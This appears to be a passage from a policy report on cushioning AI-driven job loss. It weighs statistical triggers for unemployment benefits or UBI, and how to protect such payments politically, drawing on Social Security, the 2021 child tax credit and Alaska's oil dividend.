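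At the slow speed of job loss, about 400,000 people a year, the unemployment rate would rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point each year. The Sahm rule would never trigger payments, and unemployment would take more than six years to reach the 5.5% threshold, even in the unlikely case that nobody left the labour force.

### Other statistics that could start payments

Congress could use a different statistic, or several at once.

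| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate, ages 25 to 54 | Lost jobs, whether or not people keep looking | Pay cuts, most new graduates |
| Employment rate, ages 20 to 24 | Young people whom nobody hires | Graduates in jobs below their level |
| Labour's share of income | Lower pay across the economy | Which people lost income |
| Layoffs attributed to AI | Dismissals that employers admit | Vacancies that firms never advertised |

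The best second trigger of these is the employment rate for people aged 25 to 54, which is the share of that age group with a job. It falls by the same amount whether a dismissed worker keeps looking for work or gives up, and the age limits keep baby boomers' retirement from lowering it. It comes from the same monthly survey as the unemployment rate, and a fall of one percentage point represents about 1.3 million people.

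A separate rate for people in their early twenties would be more relevant to AI's effects so far, but also less reliable. The survey reaches about 60,000 households a month, and few include a recent graduate. The rate also falls when more young people stay in education, possibly because they can't find work. A law could partly address these problems by using a twelve-month average and excluding full-time students, but it would then respond more slowly.

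Labour's share of income is total pay divided by national income. It is the only measure in the table that would detect a general fall in wages relative to profits, but it would be a poor trigger for payments. The government publishes it quarterly and revises it for years. It often rises in the first months of a recession, because profits fall faster than pay. It can also drop when profits soar, even if no one's wages have fallen. Labour's share would be more useful for setting the size of an AI dividend each year.

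A bipartisan bill discussed at a July hearing would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff (Banks 2026). Layoffs attributed to AI look like the most direct measure for triggering payments, but employers have reasons to give misleading answers. A chief executive may attribute cuts to AI when weak sales were the larger cause, because investors prefer to hear about technology. If reporting AI layoffs led to a tax, the same executive would blame weak sales instead. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, and employers hardly ever ticked the box in the first year.

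Even an honest employer may not know how many jobs AI eliminated. If a firm buys AI software, loses a large customer and closes a department in the same quarter, there is no definite number of job losses to attribute to AI. It is therefore safer to base payments on job loss from any cause and leave attribution to researchers. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends support for workers who lose a job "for any reason". Wyden's extra weeks and jobseeker's allowance work this way, but Transition Wages would require someone to decide which job losses AI caused.

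### False alarms and tampering

The Sahm rule appears to have given a false alarm in the summer of 2024. Unemployment had risen to 4.3% and the indicator passed 0.5, but no recession followed. Sahm had warned that layoffs were not the main cause of the rise, which came partly from immigrants and others entering the labour force.

The cost of a false alarm depends on which payments the trigger starts. Thirteen extra weeks of unemployment benefits at $450 a week would cost at most $11 billion if all 1.9 million of today's long-term unemployed received them. Three months of a UBI of $1,000 a month would cost $810 billion. Congress can therefore use a sensitive trigger for benefits that go only to people without work. For universal payments, it would need a higher threshold or a rule that two statistics must agree. Either safeguard would make the trigger more likely to miss real job losses, leaving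 people who have lost their income without the payments.

The statistics used to trigger payments may be missing when they are needed. There is no official US unemployment rate for October 2025, because a government shutdown prevented the survey. A three-month average that included October would have been incomplete, so the law needs a rule for missing months. A president might also interfere with the statistics. In August 2025, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. No evidence has emerged that anyone altered the figures, but the temptation would be greater if a tenth of a percentage point decided whether the government paid out $100 billion.

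A state can legally lower its insured unemployment rate by making benefits harder to claim. Requiring the Labor Department's five weekly job-search activities could have the same effect nationally. The overall unemployment and employment rates are harder to influence because they come from a survey of households. For further protection, the law could set the definitions and start payments when either of two statistics crosses its threshold, so that tampering with one couldn't block them.

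### What Congress has worked on instead

Most of the early bills in Congress on AI and jobs had no trigger and no income support for one to start. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in June 2026, reviewed the six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on the labour market. It found two main priorities, collecting better data and supporting training. The bills include the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (the Hawley–Warner proposal on reporting layoffs) and the AI Workforce Training Act.

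GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers who will be displaced next. It also questions whether pilots, grants and tax credits for employers could expand fast enough if AI's effects came sooner or were worse than those of earlier technologies. It says a fuller response would strengthen unemployment insurance, include plans for drastic change, and use policies that governments can scale up as the effects grow, which is close to an automatic trigger.

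The data bills would still help, because a law that starts payments automatically depends on an accurate measure of job loss. A better survey would also be worth having even if AI eliminates few jobs.

One of the six, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, would create a commission. The precedents are not encouraging. The commission on automation reported in 1966, after the alarm had faded. According to NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, Congress ignored two later bipartisan commissions, in 1980 and 1996, whose ideas are now in Wyden's legislation. A new commission would be most useful with a short deadline and a narrow job, such as choosing the statistics and thresholds for a bill that members of Congress had already drafted.

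Proposals since March have been more ambitious. Representative Greg Casar's token tax, with rates that rise with unemployment, would fund jobs. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announces a bill to create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. In November, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argued that uncertainty about the pace of job loss is "no excuse" for failing to help workers now.

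### Objections and ways to design around them

AEI, by contrast, argues against Wyden's plans on the grounds that nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated. It also argues that liberals are using fear of AI to build a larger government, and warns of fraud because the jobseeker's allowance resembles the pandemic benefit for people outside ordinary unemployment insurance.

The warning about fraud is well founded, because states lost a lot of money to it in 2020. A flat $250 allowance gives applicants no reason to exaggerate past earnings. It does not stop people from applying under stolen identities, so it should not start without the identity checks that the pandemic benefit lacked.

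Uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs is a weaker reason to oppose a trigger than to oppose a new permanent payment. A legislator who thinks AI will not cause mass unemployment should expect an 8.5% threshold to cost very little, and one who expects a disaster should want it in place, so both can vote for the same bill without agreeing on a forecast. That is a rare advantage on this subject. The sceptic still risks some cost, because an ordinary recession could also start the payments.

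A more serious objection is that the cost is open-ended. The Congressional Budget Office usually estimates this kind of spending by weighting possible outcomes by their probability, so a one-in-twenty chance each year of paying out $168 billion would count as $8.4 billion a year. That makes the law look affordable, but if the payments were triggered, the government would have to borrow the full $168 billion. Congress could cap spending at that amount, which would give 14 million people $1,000 a month each but 20 million people only $700. The cap would protect the budget by cutting payments when the need is greatest. It would be better to require Congress to vote on more money when spending reaches the cap, and to continue payments in the meantime.

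Legislators may also dislike giving up control and the credit for sending help. But they gave up both when they tied Social Security benefits to the cost of living, and few members of Congress want to go back to voting on each increase. A future Congress can repeal a trigger at any time.

An end date or a confirming vote would give Congress back some control, but it is crucial what happens to the payments if Congress doesn't act. Opponents can block a bill at several points, so payments are more secure if they continue until Congress votes to stop them than if they expire unless renewed. The law couldn't let one chamber stop payments alone, because the Supreme Court struck down that kind of veto in 1983. A reasonable compromise is to run payments for a year without a vote, then continue them while the statistic stays above its threshold, unless Congress passes a law ending them. To give members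 more control, the original law could guarantee a vote each year on whether to end the payments.

Of the obstacles to passing a trigger, the lack of urgency before a crisis is the hardest to fix through better design. The best time to pass one is when unemployment is low, but few voters ask for it then. Wyden's first draft did not pass even though it came out in April 2021, when unemployment was about 6% and the failures of the state systems were recent. Temporary benefits were about to expire, so supporters could have traded an extension for a permanent rule. If a recession forces Congress to pass emergency benefits again, adding a trigger to that bill may be easier than passing one in advance. The trigger would come too late for the first people to lose their jobs, but people who lost theirs later would not have to wait for Congress to act again.

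## Keeping the guarantee after it is enacted

Social Security has paid monthly pensions since 1940, but the monthly child payments that Congress created in 2021 lasted six months. Political scientists explain such differences partly by policy feedback, which is the effect of an existing programme on the politics that determine whether it survives.

### How a programme gains defenders

*Policy Feedback in the Pandemic* (Michener, 2023) describes two ways this happens. A benefit can give people the money, time or organisation to take part in politics, and their experience of receiving it can change what they think of government. Both can also work in reverse. Cash welfare for poor families pays little and comes with strict rules, and in the states with the harshest rules it seems to make recipients less politically active.

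Social Security is the standard example of a programme that kept public support after it was enacted. Support rose from 68% in 1936, before anyone had received a monthly pension, to 96% in 1944. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell shows how the pensions then gave older people a steady income, years of free time and a shared interest to defend. Organisations such as AARP formed to represent them.

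In May 1981 President Reagan proposed sharp cuts to Social Security for people who retired early, and eight days later the Senate voted 96 to 0 against them. President Bush's 2005 plan to move part of Social Security into private accounts never reached a vote, although his party controlled both chambers. Congress did raise the full pension age from 65 to 67 in 1983, but it spared almost everyone over 45, so the cut fell on younger workers who would not feel it for decades.

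People who have lost work to AI may be harder to organise than pensioners, because most unemployed people hope to leave the group by finding work, while pensioners stay in theirs for life.

### The child tax credit of 2021

The American Rescue Plan raised an existing tax credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under 6 and $3,000 for those aged 6 to 17. It also paid the full amount to parents with little or no income, many of whom had previously received only part of the credit or nothing. A family with children aged 3 and 7 could get $6,600. Half came as $550 a month from July to December 2021, and the other $3,300 after the parents filed a tax return in 2022.

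The credit reached about 62 million children. Child poverty fell to a record low of 5.2% in 2021 and rose to 12.4% the next year, according to Brookings' *The loss of the 2021 expanded Child Tax Credit deepened economic pessimism* (2026). The credit explains only part of that change, because relief cheques and extra unemployment benefits ended too. The National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026) estimates that other pandemic aid had already cut child poverty from 17% to 5.7%, and that the larger credit removed another 1.7 percentage points. The larger credit would probably have reduced child poverty more in an ordinary year, when fewer families were getting other help.

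In November 2021 the House passed a bill that would have continued the payments for a year. The Senate was split 50–50 and no Republican supported the bill, so it needed every Democrat's vote. On 19 December, four days after the last monthly payment, Joe Manchin of West Virginia announced that he would vote no. Nagle and Pecorin (2021), in *Manchin says he's a 'no' on Biden's Build Back Better*, report that he was worried about inflation and the national debt. Democrats had kept the bill's official cost down by funding programmes for only a few years, and Manchin objected that this hid the true cost. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that running all the programmes for ten years would add $3 trillion to the deficit.

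Manchin also wanted a work requirement and a household income limit of $60,000. He reportedly told colleagues that parents might spend the money on drugs, a worry that Michener calls unfounded.

Supporters had hoped that parents would make it too politically risky for Congress to let the payments end. Parents had little time to do so, and had received only half the money when Congress was deciding. They were also a minority, with about 39 million of 121 million households getting the payments, according to Washington Monthly's *Nancy Pelosi on the Child Tax Credit* (2021). The poorest parents gained the most but had the least political influence and the most paperwork. Middle-class parents had more influence, but nobody organised them effectively.

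Other voters were lukewarm. In August 2021, 57% supported the credit, while more than 80% supported programmes for older or disabled people. Among people who backed the one-year credit but opposed a permanent one, 39% told American Compass, a conservative think tank, that their main reason was dependence on government, and 37% said it was the cost. Presenting the credit as pandemic relief had won over people who would not support it afterwards.

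Recipients' voting intentions are harder to interpret. Democrats led among them by 12 points in December 2021, but Republicans led by 3 points in April 2022, according to The Week's *Voters who benefitted from Biden's expanded child tax credit now lean Republican*. Anger over the lost payments may not explain the swing, because Republicans were also gaining among other voters, and by October Democrats again led among recipients by 11 points without any new payments, according to Morning Consult's *Congressional Democrats Retake Generic Ballot Lead Among Child Tax Credit Recipients* (2022).

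There is better evidence that losing the money changed people's mood. *When Policy Shapes Perception* (Bastian and Harvey, 2026) found that each $1,000 of lost credit lowered a family's score on an index of consumer sentiment by 1.7 points, and the effect lasted at least two years. The poorest families with two school-age children lost $6,000, which implies a fall of about 10 points. These families also became more pessimistic about the government's economic policies. The start of the payments had improved their mood by less, and that estimate is much less certain. A temporary income guarantee could therefore be easy to pass and still leave people more disillusioned with government than before.

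The older part of the child tax credit survived, and the 2025 tax law raised its maximum to $2,200 and linked it to inflation. Parents who owe no income tax can receive up to $1,700 (Accounting Today, *State child tax credits held down kids poverty rates, study shows*). But parents need earnings to qualify, and *The Child Tax Credit Leaves Out Millions of Children in 2026* (Hughes, 2026) finds that many of the poorest children still do not get the full amount. Congress kept payments to working parents but ended them for parents without work, which is a bad precedent for a guarantee meant for people who have lost their jobs.

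### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid almost all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. The dividend is not in the amendment; the legislature created it later by ordinary law. The first payment was $1,000, worth about $3,300 today, according to the Juneau Empire.

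The law also set a formula. If I₁ to I₅ are the fund's net income in each of the past five years and N is the number of recipients, each person should receive

D = 0.105 × (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄ + I₅) / N

Legislators followed the formula for more than thirty years. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend in 2016, as Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?* recounts. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, reasoning that Alaska's constitution forbids setting aside revenue for a particular purpose in advance, so the formula could not require the state to pay the dividend.

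The formula is still in the law, but legislators now choose the amount each year. The figures below draw on Alaska Public Media (2017), the Juneau Empire, Fortune (2025), the Miami Herald and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

| Year | Paid per person | Due under the formula, roughly | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | $2,052 | 50% |
| 2017 | $1,100 | $2,350 | 47% |
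| 2023 | $1,312 | $3,900 | 34% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,800 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs | $3,800 | 32% |

Payments have been higher in some other years, including $3,284 in 2022, an election year. Brooks (2025), in *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, notes that legislators have tended to approve larger dividends when they are up for election.

The dividend shrank because it comes out of the same money as the state's other spending. Alaska has no income tax or state sales tax, and the fund supplies more than 60% of its general budget, according to the Juneau Independent. Legislators therefore have to choose between cutting the dividend, cutting services and introducing a tax. In 2026 a family of four received $10,400 less than the formula would have paid, whatever its income. An income tax that raised the same sum would have taken far more from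 the rich and far less from the poor. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (2024) estimates that up to 15% of Alaska's children would be poor without the dividend, compared with 10% with it, but that this effect has weakened since 2000 as inflation has reduced the dividend's value.

Alaska's dividend seems to have created defenders. *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) found that a 10% increase in the payment, about $190, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mainly among young and poor people. In a survey that ImpactAlpha describes, 64% of Alaskans said they would rather pay higher state taxes than lose the dividend, up from 29% in 1984. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 promising full dividends, but the legislature would not fund them.

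These voters have kept the dividend from being abolished but have not protected its size. Everyone would notice if the payment stopped, but few people know how much the formula would have paid them. In 2017 the state did not publish that figure, and an Anchorage resident wrote to officials and reporters to ask why.

Public ownership has given Alaska's dividend only limited protection. The state constitution keeps legislators from spending the Permanent Fund's principal, but it lets them spend the earnings on anything. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* explains that the constitution doesn't guarantee the principal's real value either, because the legislature has to approve a transfer each year to offset inflation. A federal fund of AI stock created by ordinary law would have even less protection, since a later Congress could sell the shares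 as well as keep the dividends.

### States that have banned local payments

During and after the pandemic, more than 150 American cities and counties tried guaranteed-income programmes, many of them with federal relief money. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota then banned local governments from giving cash without a work requirement. Democratic governors in Arizona and Wisconsin vetoed similar bans. In Texas the attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued to stop Harris County, which includes Houston, from paying about 1,900 poor households $500 a month, and the state supreme court blocked the plan.

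A typical trial pays a few hundred people for a year or two. It can attract opponents across the state without creating a group of voters who could protect it. States cannot ban a federal payment, but they could obstruct one that relied on their agencies. That is a good reason to pay a national guarantee through the Treasury, even where state offices know the recipients better.

### Whether people without work could defend their income

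Some writers on AI think that a guarantee would be least secure just when people most needed it. Workers can strike, and governments depend on them for taxes and as soldiers and officials. If machines did their work and generated the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to keep people content and could cut their income with little risk to themselves. Leicht considers this a central weakness of a UBI.

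Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by comparing AI to oil, which lets some governments earn money without investing in their people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that this could happen without anyone seizing power. Firms and states serve people partly because they depend on them, and that dependence could fade as each organisation replaces people with AI for its own sensible reasons.

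An older theory explains why a promise of income might not be enough. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites gave ordinary people the vote to avoid revolution. In a simple version of their model, the poor gain from a revolt if

θ > μ

where θ is the share of income that goes to the rich and μ is the share of the economy that a revolt would destroy. If the rich receive 80% and a revolt would destroy half of the economy, the poor would end up with 50% of the original income instead of 20%. The elite could offer them money instead, but once the unrest passed it could stop paying. People would believe the offer only if they could threaten to revolt again fairly often. Otherwise the elite has to give them something harder to take back, such as the vote.

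Automation could raise θ, giving people more reason to revolt. But if machines also policed the streets, revolt would be harder, and promises of future income would become less believable.

One reply is that people without jobs could still vote. In a largely automated economy, most voters would depend on the guarantee, so a party that cut it would run a serious risk of losing office. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still spends heavily on its citizens. Kulveit and co-authors argue, however, that elections could continue while voters lost influence, because the owners of AI could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

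Pensioners are better evidence against the argument, since they keep their benefits without working. But most workers expect to draw a pension themselves and have parents who already do, and pensioners can say that they paid in. Poor parents without work have had much less protection. The main federal grant for cash welfare has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year since 1996, and inflation has cut its value roughly in half. People without work can still have power, but it helps a great deal if others think they have earned their income.

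A third reply, that companies need customers, is weak. Suppose a company pays $100 in tax, the government gives the money to a customer, and the customer spends it on the company's products, which cost $70 to make. The company is then $70 worse off than if it had paid no tax and made no sale. Companies can also sell to rich people, governments and each other.

The argument does not fit the next few years well, because even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, a government would still depend on the many people with jobs. The argument becomes more convincing as automation approaches all work. A nearer danger is that legislators could cut the payment even while everyone can still vote. Alaska's elected legislators cut a popular payment by about two-thirds because they found that easier than passing a tax.

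### Safeguards and how to undo them

Congress cannot stop a later Congress from changing an ordinary law, but it can make cuts slower or more politically damaging for those who want them.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How a government could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional protection | Repeal by a simple majority | A new amendment, a narrow court ruling or a tiny payment |
| Shares held by individuals | Spending the dividends on something else | Forced transfers, special taxes or letting people sell |
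| Universal coverage | Singling out recipients as undeserving | Income limits that tighten over time |
| Indexing | Erosion by inflation | A freeze or a less generous index |
| Dedicated revenue | Competition with other spending | Diverting the tax or letting it shrink |

A constitutional amendment would give the guarantee the strongest protection, but it would be almost impossible to enact because so many states would have to ratify it. The amendment would also have to specify an amount or a formula, because guaranteeing only "an adequate income" would leave courts and legislators to decide what was adequate.

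Individual shares would avoid Alaska's main weakness, because dividends would go directly to the owners instead of through the state budget. But governments have taken individual accounts before. From late 2010, Hungary's government pressed about three million people to hand over their private pension savings by threatening their future state pensions. Owners can also lose the protection by selling their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply. A ban on sales would prevent that, but it would also keep laid-off workers from selling shares in an emergency.

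Universal coverage gives more voters a reason to object to cuts. Nearly all British pensioners received a winter fuel payment until July 2024, when the Labour government restricted it to the poorest. In June 2025, after months of protest, the government restored the payment to most of those who had lost it. But the American child credit also reached most middle-class families, and few of them fought for it. Broad coverage seems to protect a payment best when people have received it for years and someone organises them.

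Indexing protects people from cuts they might not notice, but a government can suspend it. Britain froze most working-age benefits for four years from 2016 while continuing to raise pensions. Even without a freeze, a payment indexed only to prices would fall behind average incomes in a fast-growing economy.

A dedicated tax lets recipients claim the benefit as their own. Franklin Roosevelt said that with the payroll tax in place, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". But benefits then depend on one source of money, and payroll tax revenue would fall as jobs disappeared. A broad tax on capital would be safer, though recipients could not say that they had paid for the benefit out of their wages.

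The most practical American design would cover everyone, index payments to average income and have its own dedicated revenue, none of which needs a constitutional amendment. Michener also recommends that benefits last a long time, start immediately, be delivered centrally and require little paperwork. Of these, the 2021 child credit fully provided only central delivery, through the IRS. To avoid Alaska's problem, the law should also require the Treasury to tell every recipient each year how much the formula provides and how much Congress has approved.
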